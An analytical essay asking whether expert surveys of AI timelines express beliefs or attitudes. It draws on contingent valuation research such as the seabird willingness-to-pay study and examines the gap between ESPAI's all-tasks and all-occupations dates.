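# Do expert surveys of AI timelines measure beliefs or attitudes?

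## What timeline surveys ask, and what would make an answer a belief

AI timeline surveys ask people who work on AI when machines will reach some milestone, usually matching or surpassing human workers, or how likely that is by a given year. Journalists and policy analysts quote the answers as expert forecasts. In one of the largest surveys, run in October 2023, researchers asked about every task gave even odds that unaided machines could do them all better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Researchers from the same pool who were asked about every occupation gave even odds by 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so one might expect the two dates to be close. Perhaps the researchers understood the questions differently, or perhaps their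 answers reflected something other than settled expectations, such as how they feel about AI or what a phrase happened to bring to mind.

### How a survey arrives at a date

The 2023 survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, or 15 per cent. Grace, who led the survey, explains in *FAQ*, an account of its methods, that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers also paid respondents. They took both measures to avoid a sample full of people who already had a cause to promote. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people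 answered about tasks and only 774 about occupations.

These are people who know how AI systems work. They have no particular training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 50 per cent chance that the milestone arrives by 2045, and the survey's result comes from these pairs. Half of the respondents receive the probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and fill in the years, while the other half receive the years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and fill in the probabilities. In both cases, the three pairs are points on a cumulative probability curve, F(t), which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by time t. The curve cannot fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050.

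The analysts then fit a smooth curve through each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, so the fit to three points is approximate. Finally they average the curves of all n respondents:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The median year is the year in which this average curve reaches one half. That is what 2047 means.

The median year of the averaged curve need not be any respondent's opinion. Suppose half the respondents were sure the milestone would come within ten years and the other half were sure it would take more than a century. The average curve would climb to 50 per cent, then stay flat for ninety years, and a tiny change in the mix of respondents could move the median year from one end of the flat stretch to the other. Gamma curves also climb towards 100 per cent, so the method cannot represent the view that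 the milestone may never come. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both fitting the curves and averaging them depend on the analyst's judgement.

### From Michie's poll to ESPAI

Surveys of AI timelines date back to the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to get "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces his results. The largest group, 25 per cent, chose more than fifty years, or after about 2022. Another 19 per cent chose fifty years and 17 per cent chose twenty. All the printed percentages add up to only 62, so they are best treated as rough.

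In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the summer workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked the audience to vote on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent chose more than fifty years and another 41 per cent chose never. Voters chose from set options and weren't asked for probabilities, so their answers don't show how sure they were.

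Later surveys asked for the pairs described above, or at least for a 50 per cent year.

| Asked in | Who answered | Milestone | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Doing most human professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
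| 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences (ESPAI) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences (ESPAI) | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues (ESPAI) | The same | 2047 |

In Müller and Bostrom's own 2012–13 survey, the result depends heavily on the summary statistic. The median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose years up to 5000 and a few chose years near the end of that range. Both figures exclude the 4 per cent of respondents who ticked "never" for a 50 per cent chance. For a 90 per cent chance, 16.5 per cent ticked "never".

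Müller and Bostrom also remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever people are asked, but the table gives this limited support. If the predicted date kept receding as time passed, it would look more like a comfortable distance than a forecast. The gaps between the survey date and the predicted date range from 24 to 45 years, though, and most rows differ in both the milestone and the group surveyed. The cleanest comparison is between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds, which asked the same question of researchers who had published at the same conferences. Over those six years, the predicted date moved one year earlier, so the predicted wait fell by seven years. A forecast of a calendar date should change about this much when people see little reason to revise it.

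### Where expert dates stand now

The most recent expert timeline comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers that began in 2025. It also includes superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

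The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast whether and when the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened at all.

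The median expert put the probability of agreement at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to quote without its condition. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and by 2065 at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. Her unconditional even-odds year would therefore fall between the two. Because the question is about agreement, a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and five years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2050.

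The latest ESPAI estimate available for comparison is still 2047, from the 2023 round. Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have come out since. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey. Newer surveys of AI researchers have made news for other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers concerns about the technology. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey's headline finding that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

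Some forecasters outside the surveys expect much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the automated ones. That milestone is narrower than LEAP's, and the forecasters are a handful of people who model the question for a living. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050, though it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

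### Three things an answer could be

Suppose a researcher answers a timeline survey with "2050". The simplest interpretation is that she has reported a belief, meaning a judgement about how probable an event is. Such a judgement stays the same when the event is described in other words, grows with the time allowed, and changes when evidence comes in. It can also be vague, so a person who honestly thinks "around the middle of the century" may write 2045 one day and 2055 the next.

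She may instead have expressed an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI that she turned into a number because the form required one. This suspicion comes from research on what people say they would pay for public goods, above all a study in which the amount people offered to protect seabirds barely changed with the number of birds. "Attitude" here has its everyday and psychological sense. Philosophers also use the term "propositional attitudes" for believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. In that sense a belief is itself an attitude, and the contrast disappears.

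The attitude reading also has a difficulty, because feelings about AI do not imply particular dates in any obvious way. An enthusiast and a frightened person might give the same early year, one out of hope and the other out of fear. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences devoted to building general AI gave a median of 2040, while those from a philosophy conference with many critics of the field gave 2048. Enthusiasm may have shortened the first group's dates, but people who already expect general AI soon also have a good reason to attend a conference about it, so the difference is weak evidence for the attitude reading.

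A third possibility is that "2050" did not exist in any form until she read the question. The standard account of such constructed judgments comes from the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They wanted to explain why people often change sides when asked the same political question twice, and why small changes in wording or order shift poll results. They argued that most people have no single ready-made opinion on most issues, but hold a range of considerations, many of them conflicting. A question brings some of these to mind, recent events and earlier questions make some easier to recall, and the person answers based on the balance of those they recall.

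Zaller and Feldman wrote about the public and politics, but extending their account to experts and probabilities is plausible. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6 per cent of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Müller and Bostrom put a list of research approaches before their date question to get people thinking about what the milestone would involve. A researcher who hasn't thought much about timing might recall a model that impressed her last month, then a robot that fell over, and settle on thirty years. If the question had been worded differently, she might have thought only of the robot and answered differently.

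An answer worked out on the spot can still be a belief, though. Few people have memorized the distance from Madrid to Warsaw, but someone who knows the map will give much the same figure however the question is phrased. The answer counts as a belief if the person's knowledge, rather than the wording, determines it.

### Five tests

Nobody can look inside a respondent, so the evidence has to come from how answers behave. Five tests bear on it.

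- Same answer under redescription. Two descriptions of one event should get one probability. If one event guarantees another, the guaranteed event must be at least as likely.
- Agreement between formats. A person who gives 2050 as her 50 per cent year should say "50 per cent" when someone asks for the chance by 2050. Both answers describe one point on her curve.
- Growth with the time allowed. An event with a steady 2 per cent chance each year has an 18 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 64 per cent chance within fifty. Beliefs need not follow this particular pattern, but people who give nearly the same figure for both periods owe an explanation.
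- Movement with evidence and not with feeling. News about what AI systems can do should shift the date. A change of mood that carries no such news should leave it alone.
- Correspondence with outcomes. Across many forecasts, events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time.

The best way to run the first three is a split-sample test, in which randomly assigned groups see different versions of a question. A respondent who sees both versions may adjust one answer to fit the other and so look more consistent than she is.

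Failing a test is evidence that an answer does not reflect a settled belief, but it does not show what the answer reflects instead. If a change in wording changes the answer, the new wording may have prompted a feeling or brought different facts to mind, and distinguishing these requires the fourth test. Respondents may also have read the two versions as describing different events, in which case their beliefs could be consistent.

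The outcome test differs from the others because a belief can be badly wrong and still be a belief. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. This is evidence against the experts' accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether they believed their forecasts. A long run of accurate forecasts, however, would be hard to explain if the numbers expressed only feelings. An expert who studied the trends and concluded 2060 could be wrong by decades and still have held a belief, if she would have given the same year in answer to a reworded question and if she moved it earlier when a machine did something she had thought was ten years off.

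## The seabird study and the case that survey numbers express attitudes

The evidence that a survey number can express a feeling comes mostly from contingent valuation, which estimates the worth of a good that has no market by asking people what they would pay for it. Economists use it for goods such as clean rivers and wildlife, which many people value without using or visiting them. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, one group of economists put the loss from missed recreation at $4 million, while a contingent valuation study for the state of Alaska found that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) cites both figures, and Carson led the study behind the larger one.

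Exxon expected a claim of this kind and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine whether such surveys give valid answers.

### The birds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe the test they devised in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. It concerned migratory waterfowl, though people often remember it as a study of seabirds. The waterfowl died after landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. Pond owners could prevent the deaths by covering the ponds with wire netting, and households would bear the cost through higher prices.

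The economists recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta, far from the ponds, and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the questionnaire. The versions differed only in how many birds the netting would save each year. In all three, the economists asked for the most the household would agree to pay annually. The main analysis covered 855 answers.

| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Answers |
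|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

When the number of birds to be saved was a hundred times larger, the mean amount people offered to pay rose by a tenth and the median did not change. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and he later wrote that the result surprised him.

The study does not rule out that the number of birds affected people's offers. Individual offers ranged from nothing to more than $1,000, and the economists calculated that they would have needed at least twice as many respondents to confirm a gap of the size they saw. Even if that gap was real, it was tiny compared with the difference in the number of birds.

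Other facts about the respondents did predict their offers. In the economists' preferred model, people who agreed that the death of any waterfowl is a serious problem offered more in all three versions. This pattern doesn't favour either side. We would expect it if the offers expressed concern about dying birds in general, but an economist would also expect it of people who know what they want, since those who care more should pay more.

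A companion experiment on oil spills with another 1,607 people gave a similar result. Some respondents valued a programme to limit damage from small spills only, while others valued one that covered both small and large spills. When people named their own amounts, the average was higher for the smaller programme. Other respondents saw a price and said whether they would pay it. At $1,000, 34 per cent agreed, but only 3 per cent of people who named their own amounts offered that much.

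Carson objects that respondents in the bird study also read that the deaths came to "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl that migrate along the route. The real proportions are roughly 0.02, 0.2 and 2 per cent, but the wording makes them sound alike, and someone who cares about the survival of the population could reasonably treat all three as minor. Carson reports that the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the exercise in the same setting with losses of 1 and 10 per cent and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay.

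The objection weakens the claim that respondents ignored a quantity they cared about. But they were asked about saving a stated number of birds, and that number hardly affected how much they offered.

### A price that depends on the list

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a related problem in 1992. Bishop (2018) reviews their work in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*. In a telephone survey around Vancouver, one group of residents put a monetary value on a long list of environmental services that included wilderness, parks, clean air and disaster preparedness. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group began with disaster preparedness, and a third heard only about rescue equipment and personnel.

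| Good | Group that began with the full list | Group that began with disaster preparedness | Group that heard only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People gave a similar amount for whichever they valued first, even though the full list includes disaster preparedness, which includes rescue. But the mean value of the rescue equipment fell from $123 to $14 when people started with the full list and worked down to it. Economists call it embedding when people value a good less as part of a larger package than on its own.

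Standard economics allows for some of this. A household that has just paid for a long list of services has less money left and may feel less need for another. Carson argues that such effects can be large for public goods. Critics doubt that these effects could explain a ninefold drop, especially since the sums are small compared with most incomes.

Kahneman and Knetsch thought people were buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of giving to a good cause. A small cause may provide about as much of it as a large one. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran eleven experiments and found results that generally fit neither this explanation nor the idea that people keep a fixed budget for each kind of good. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) suggests instead that people often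 judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is offered.

### From a picture to a number

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, proposed a mechanism that starts with what a person imagines and does not require anyone to be paying for a warm glow. Nobody can picture 20,000 dying birds, so a respondent probably pictures one, exhausted, soaked in black oil and unable to escape. This typical example, or prototype, stands for the whole set, and it looks the same whether the set contains 2,000 birds or 200,000.

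The picture automatically arouses a favourable or unfavourable emotional evaluation, which can be weak or strong. Kahneman and colleagues regard this evaluation as the core of an attitude. People can express it in many ways, such as a frown, a vote, a rating of importance or an offer of money.

The respondent must then turn the strength of the feeling into dollars. This part of the argument is based on research on how people judge sensations. Suppose an experimenter plays a series of tones and asks listeners to give each a number for its loudness, with no upper limit. If everyone learns that the first tone counts as 10, the numbers are reasonably comparable. Without such a reference value, which psychologists call a modulus, one listener may use numbers around 5 and another numbers around 500, even if they agree that one tone is twice as loud as another. Contingent valuation surveys don't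 supply a modulus. Nobody tells respondents, for example, that cleaning up a certain lake counts as $50.

Kahneman and colleagues summarise the idea in an equation:

X = A + S + e

X is the answer, A is the evaluation that all forms of response share, S is whatever is specific to the question, and e is error. They expect A to matter much more than S, but S is not zero. For example, when people acted as jurors in cases against companies, the company's size affected how many dollars they awarded but not how outrageous they found its behaviour.

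The theory makes predictions about size, ranking and variance.

If survey answers express attitudes, size should have little effect on them unless something draws attention to it. Besides the bird study, Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey in which residents of four western US states would pay 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. British respondents would pay 29 per cent more to prevent three times as many road injuries. The largest effect they mention is from a study of chlorinated drinking water, where multiplying the risk by 600 raised the average offer from $3.78 to $15.23, or about 16 per cent for each doubling. In the bird study, each doubling of the number of birds added between 1 and 2 per cent.

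Dollar answers should also rank issues in much the same order as other expressions of attitude. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who judged 37 public problems. Some visitors said how much they would pay towards a solution, while others rated their political support for it, the satisfaction they would get from contributing or the importance of the problem. The ranking by dollars correlated with the other rankings at 0.76 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is nearly as high as sampling error allows. This is only modest evidence for the theory, because people with well-defined economic preferences would also offer more for what they consider important.

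The prediction about variance is more distinctive. If each person uses a private unit, people should give widely different dollar amounts but rank the problems in a similar order. In the museum study, differences between the problems accounted for only 4 per cent of the variance in dollar answers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for the ratings. Most of the rest came from noise or from people who gave high or low amounts for every problem. When the researchers replaced each person's amounts with their ranking of the problems, the share rose to 23 per cent, close to the 26 to 28 per cent for ratings treated the same way. The change was even larger for the experimental jurors' awards, where the share rose from 6 to 42 per cent after the researchers took logarithms, which reduce the influence of very large amounts.

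Kahneman and colleagues say that researchers who have looked for links between how much people offer and their wealth or concern for the environment have usually found weak links or none. They admit, however, that they cannot say how much of the difference between people is arbitrary.

### Borrowing a number from the question

A respondent without a unit of her own may take one from the question. This is anchoring, in which a number shown in or before a question pulls the answer toward it. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) studied anchoring in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, using questions about money and questions of fact.

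Visitors to the same museum answered five questions, including how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and how tall the tallest redwood in California is. One group gave its answers directly. The other groups first said whether the right amount was more or less than a number that the researchers varied between groups.

People who first considered $5 for the seabirds offered $20.30 on average, while those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. The redwood estimates also shifted, averaging 282 feet after an anchor of 180 feet and 844 feet after an anchor of 1,200 feet.

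These results are often cited against contingent valuation. They show that a stated sum can depend heavily on a number the researcher chose arbitrarily, but not that the sum expresses an attitude. Visitors who guessed 844 feet were presumably trying to estimate a height they knew little about, not voicing approval of redwoods, and the anchor seemed to offer a clue. The redwood estimates also moved more than the seabird offers did, relative to the distance between the anchors. Anchoring is a sign that people had no firm number in mind, which is equally compatible with a vague belief, a feeling without a unit, or a judgment formed on the spot.

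The experiment may also help explain why so many people agreed to pay $1,000 in the oil-spill survey, because it found that merely considering a large number made that number seem more plausible. Averaged over the five questions, 4.3 per cent of the people who answered without an anchor gave a figure above the highest anchor. When other people had to say whether that anchor was too high or too low, 21.6 per cent said it was too low.

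Carson instead attributes gaps between formats to incentives. He argues that a yes-or-no question resembles a vote and gives people different incentives from a question that lets them name any amount, so rational respondents should answer the two differently. This may explain part of the gap, but Green and colleagues found the same pattern in the factual questions, such as the height of a tree, where respondents had nothing to gain by exaggerating. They concluded that anchoring was the more likely cause. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that the chance assignment of prices to individual questionnaires can also shift the estimated value.

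Answers that depend on an arbitrary starting point can still be orderly. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first price a person offers may come from an irrelevant number, but she sets later prices relative to it, offering more for what she likes better and for larger amounts. Viewed alone, her later answers appear to reflect consistent preferences.

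The same could happen with dates. One researcher might say 2040 for an easier milestone and 2060 for a harder one, while another says 2070 and 2120. Both put the milestones in a sensible order, which suggests they know something about relative difficulty, but this does not show that either has good grounds for the date they gave the easier milestone.

### The defence

Both sides in the argument over contingent valuation had a stake in it. Exxon paid for the bird study, and Carson has spent much of his career conducting such surveys, some for governments seeking compensation for environmental damage.

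In the early 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to consider whether the method was reliable. As Bishop recounts, the panel's 1993 report described embedding as "perhaps the most important internal argument against the reliability" of the method. The panel agreed with the critics that if people answer as though they were giving to charity, their answers indicate approval of a programme and not what they would pay for it.

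The panel found that well-conducted studies could still provide "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It recommended interviewing people in person, reminding them of other things they could buy, and framing the question as a vote. It also wanted studies meant for court to pass a scope test, which checks whether people asked about a larger amount of the good offer to pay more than a separate group asked about a smaller amount.

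In a 1997 review, Carson found 30 split-sample tests in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. He emphasizes two large surveys with face-to-face interviews, one on pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and the other on a conservation zone in Australia. In both, people would pay nearly twice as much for the larger programme. Carson takes this as proof that the method doesn't inevitably produce answers that are insensitive to size.

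Kahneman and colleagues dispute the Los Angeles result. The smaller programme would help two little-known kinds of fish, while the larger one would also help bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more for the larger programme because eagles are more appealing than fish, not because it helped more species. The attitude theory also predicts higher offers in this case, since adding eagles changes what respondents picture. Results are harder to dismiss when a test adds more of the same thing, as the bird study did.

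Insensitivity can also have innocent causes. Respondents may doubt that a government could deliver the larger programme, or they may be satisfied with the smaller one or even prefer it. Bishop describes a survey in northern Wisconsin, where people would pay more to increase the number of wolves to 300 than to 800. Many feared that a larger population would threaten pets, livestock and deer.

The two sides also disagree about how much offers should rise with the size of the good. The panel's test requires only that offers for the larger good be higher by more than chance would explain. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter standard. If a programme has two parts, what people would pay for the whole should equal what they would pay for the first part plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first, with a small allowance for the money spent. If people offer 10 per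 cent more for ten times as much, a study can pass the panel's test and still fall far short of Diamond's standard.

Carson accepts the logic of Diamond's test but doubts that it is fair in practice. Respondents have to imagine that they have already received and paid for something, and people fail such tests even with ordinary purchases. In one experiment, students used real money to buy vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal, and their prices for the parts were inconsistent with their prices for the whole. Another experiment found similar inconsistencies with orange juice, pens and disposable cameras.

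Bishop argues from such cases that embedding cannot simply come from good feelings about worthy causes, because people don't feel virtuous for buying a dessert. This is a good argument against the warm-glow explanation, but a weaker one against Kahneman and colleagues, who suspect that attitudes guide many ordinary choices too. Above all, the experiments suggest that people often lack a settled idea of what they would pay for things they don't regularly buy.

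In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing articles by Carson and Jerry Hausman, an economist who had worked with Exxon. Hausman called his article "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless". Carson argued that research since the early 1990s had either answered the critics' main objections or shown that the same problems occur in real markets.

His strongest evidence compares survey answers with what people do. He and his colleagues collected 616 cases in which researchers had estimated the value of the same good both from a survey and from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing spot. The survey estimates averaged 89 per cent of the behavioural ones, and the correlation between them was 0.78. Surveys worded like an actual ballot measure have also produced results close to those of the vote.

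It is hard to see how purely expressive numbers could do so well. However, most of these comparisons involve things people use, while the dispute is mainly about things they will never see. Kahneman and colleagues add that a survey's success in predicting a vote under one wording is little evidence of the result under another. In a later review, Bishop supports Carson's view that warm glow is no reason to reject the method, but he lists scope failures and embedding as priorities for further research.

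### One version or several

Whether people seem to notice quantity depends partly on how many versions of the question they see. Each person judges one amount in a split-sample test and several in a within-person test.

Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the Desvousges study, later argued that split-sample tests hold people to an unusually strict standard. Shoppers can normally compare a small package with a large one before they decide. Someone who sees only the figure of 20,000 birds has no way to tell whether that is a lot.

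Kahneman and colleagues agree that people are more sensitive to quantity when they compare several amounts, but they attribute this to the comparison itself, which draws attention to the number and provides a standard for judging it. Such comparisons therefore show what people think when they consider quantity, not whether they considered it in their original answer.

Even when people respond to quantity, they may simply add it to their feelings about the subject. In a study by Kahneman and Ritov, people judged declines of different sizes in the populations of various animals. A larger decline made about the same difference to their judgments for popular and unpopular species. If they had cared about the number of animals lost, it should have mattered most for the species they loved best. People seemed to treat size as one more feature of the story, as if thinking "I like dolphins, and this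 is a big drop".

Comparison can also change which problem people favour. Museum visitors stated how much they would pay to address various problems, considering one at a time. When a public health problem was paired with an ecological one, only 41 per cent of those who gave different amounts for the two offered more for public health. Other visitors had to choose between the two problems, and 66 per cent of their choices were for public health. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people compare an ecological problem only with other ecological problems until something prompts them to make a broader comparison.

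### From birds to dates

In a timeline survey, the number of birds corresponds to the number of years allowed or the breadth of the event. A researcher asked when machines could do every occupation may picture a robot nurse or plumber and answer according to how plausible the image seems. If so, her answer may change little whether the question allows twenty years or fifty, or whether it covers one occupation or all of them.

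The dates that half of the ESPAI respondents received may have suggested a reasonable range to them, much as the offered prices of $5 and $400 did in the seabird study.

In AI surveys, respondents answer in percentages, odds or years instead of dollars. Percentages stop at 100, but odds and years have no upper limit, so under the theory, answers in odds or years should be more extreme. The few very late years that raised the mean in Müller and Bostrom's survey fit this pattern, but they would also appear if some respondents sincerely believed that human-level AI is centuries away.

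The distinction between within-person and between-person scope tests also applies to ESPAI. Each respondent sees all three of her points together, so if her probabilities rise with the years, that is a within-person result. The dates for all tasks and for all occupations come from different people, so the gap between them is closer to the seabird study.

One major difference is that an arrival date has a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet, while nothing outside a person determines what saving a bird is worth to her. Boyle points out that researchers can never observe the true value in a contingent valuation study. So sincere answers can look strange. Someone may want 300 wolves but not 800, or may object to companies letting birds die in oil but care little about how many die. But a forecaster's probabilities must not fall as the time allowed grows, regardless of how she feels about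 the milestone.

Neglect of quantity is therefore easier to recognise as a mistake in a forecast, but a mistaken forecast doesn't necessarily express an attitude. Kahneman and colleagues say that thinking in prototypes also causes errors about probability. In their best-known example, people read a description of a woman named Linda who sounds like a feminist. Many then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People can make this error without having any feelings about Linda.

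People's numbers can also shift when a question has a true answer. For example, the average estimate of the height of California's tallest redwood tripled when the question mentioned a larger number.

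## Automating all tasks against automating all occupations

ESPAI asked one random group of respondents when all tasks could be automated and another when all occupations could be. In the 2023 round, their answers gave dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The offers in the bird study also came from separate random groups.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the task question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Here "the task" means the whole occupation, so the definition treats a job as one large task. Both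 questions include instructions to ignore aspects of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues give these years for a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259 answers) | 2136 (97 answers) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461 answers) | 2164 (202 answers) | 104 years |
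| 2023 | 2047 (1,714 answers) | 2116 (774 answers) | 69 years |

The occupation date from the 2016 survey appears as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table, a difference too small to matter here. The dates for all tasks and all occupations both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the gap between them has never been less than 69 years. The gap is much narrower at the early end of the curve, where the averaged 2023 answers reached a 10 per cent chance in 2027 for all tasks and in 2037 for all occupations.

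### Which milestone should come first

Suppose that every occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any given job, and therefore the job. Full automation of labor would then arrive on the same day as HLMI or earlier. It could be earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation, but it could not be later. If F_T(t) is the chance that machines can do all tasks by year t, and F_O(t) is the chance that they can do all occupations, then:

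F_O(t) ≥ F_T(t) for every year t

The answers run the other way. Adamczewski publishes the median answers from 2023 as respondents typed them, before any curve fitting.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
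| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in the raw answers and in both answer formats, so the analysts' methods did not create it. In the last row, the occupation question covered a period ten years longer than the task question did, but its median probability was only a fifth as high.

No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views. The mean probability was 55 per cent for automating all tasks within 40 years and 25 per cent for automating all occupations within 50, a difference of 30 points. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points. So if both groups understood the questions as the analysts do, at least three in ten of these researchers would give inconsistent answers when asked both, rating all tasks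 within 40 years as more likely than all occupations within 50.

The occupation date is also a poor summary of people's answers. Adamczewski found that the probabilities implied for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 per cent. The two clusters roughly balance in 2116, which could happen even if few respondents had that year in mind. The answers about tasks also vary widely, but they never form two clusters like this.

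### One event or two

Adamczewski regards the two questions as framings of the same question, and the survey's designers began with a similar idea. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) list the occupation question among three "different framings" for eliciting predictions of HLMI. They call it "logically similar" to the task question, but note that it emphasised the consequences for employment. If both questions describe the same event, the answers fail the first test of belief, that redescribing an event should not change the probability assigned to it. But calling this a framing effect doesn't explain why respondents give later dates for occupations than for tasks.

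Respondents may instead have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon decides whether to operate, changes the plan when something unexpected happens and takes responsibility for the result. Someone who thinks of tasks as short, well-specified pieces of work might expect machines to master all of them decades before a machine could do a surgeon's job. Both dates could then be sincere and consistent. Others may have assumed, despite the instruction to think about feasibility, that an occupation is automated only when employers replace the people in it.

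Professional readers have made that second mistake. In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that the occupation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The review defines HLMI correctly in its summary, but its chapter on forecasting methods wrongly defines it as machines that match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition from 2012–13. Grace and colleagues explained in 2018 that they had started from it and made it more demanding. The error matters because a gap of decades between "most professions" and "all occupations" would not be surprising. The review is weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question, since language models drafted most of it.

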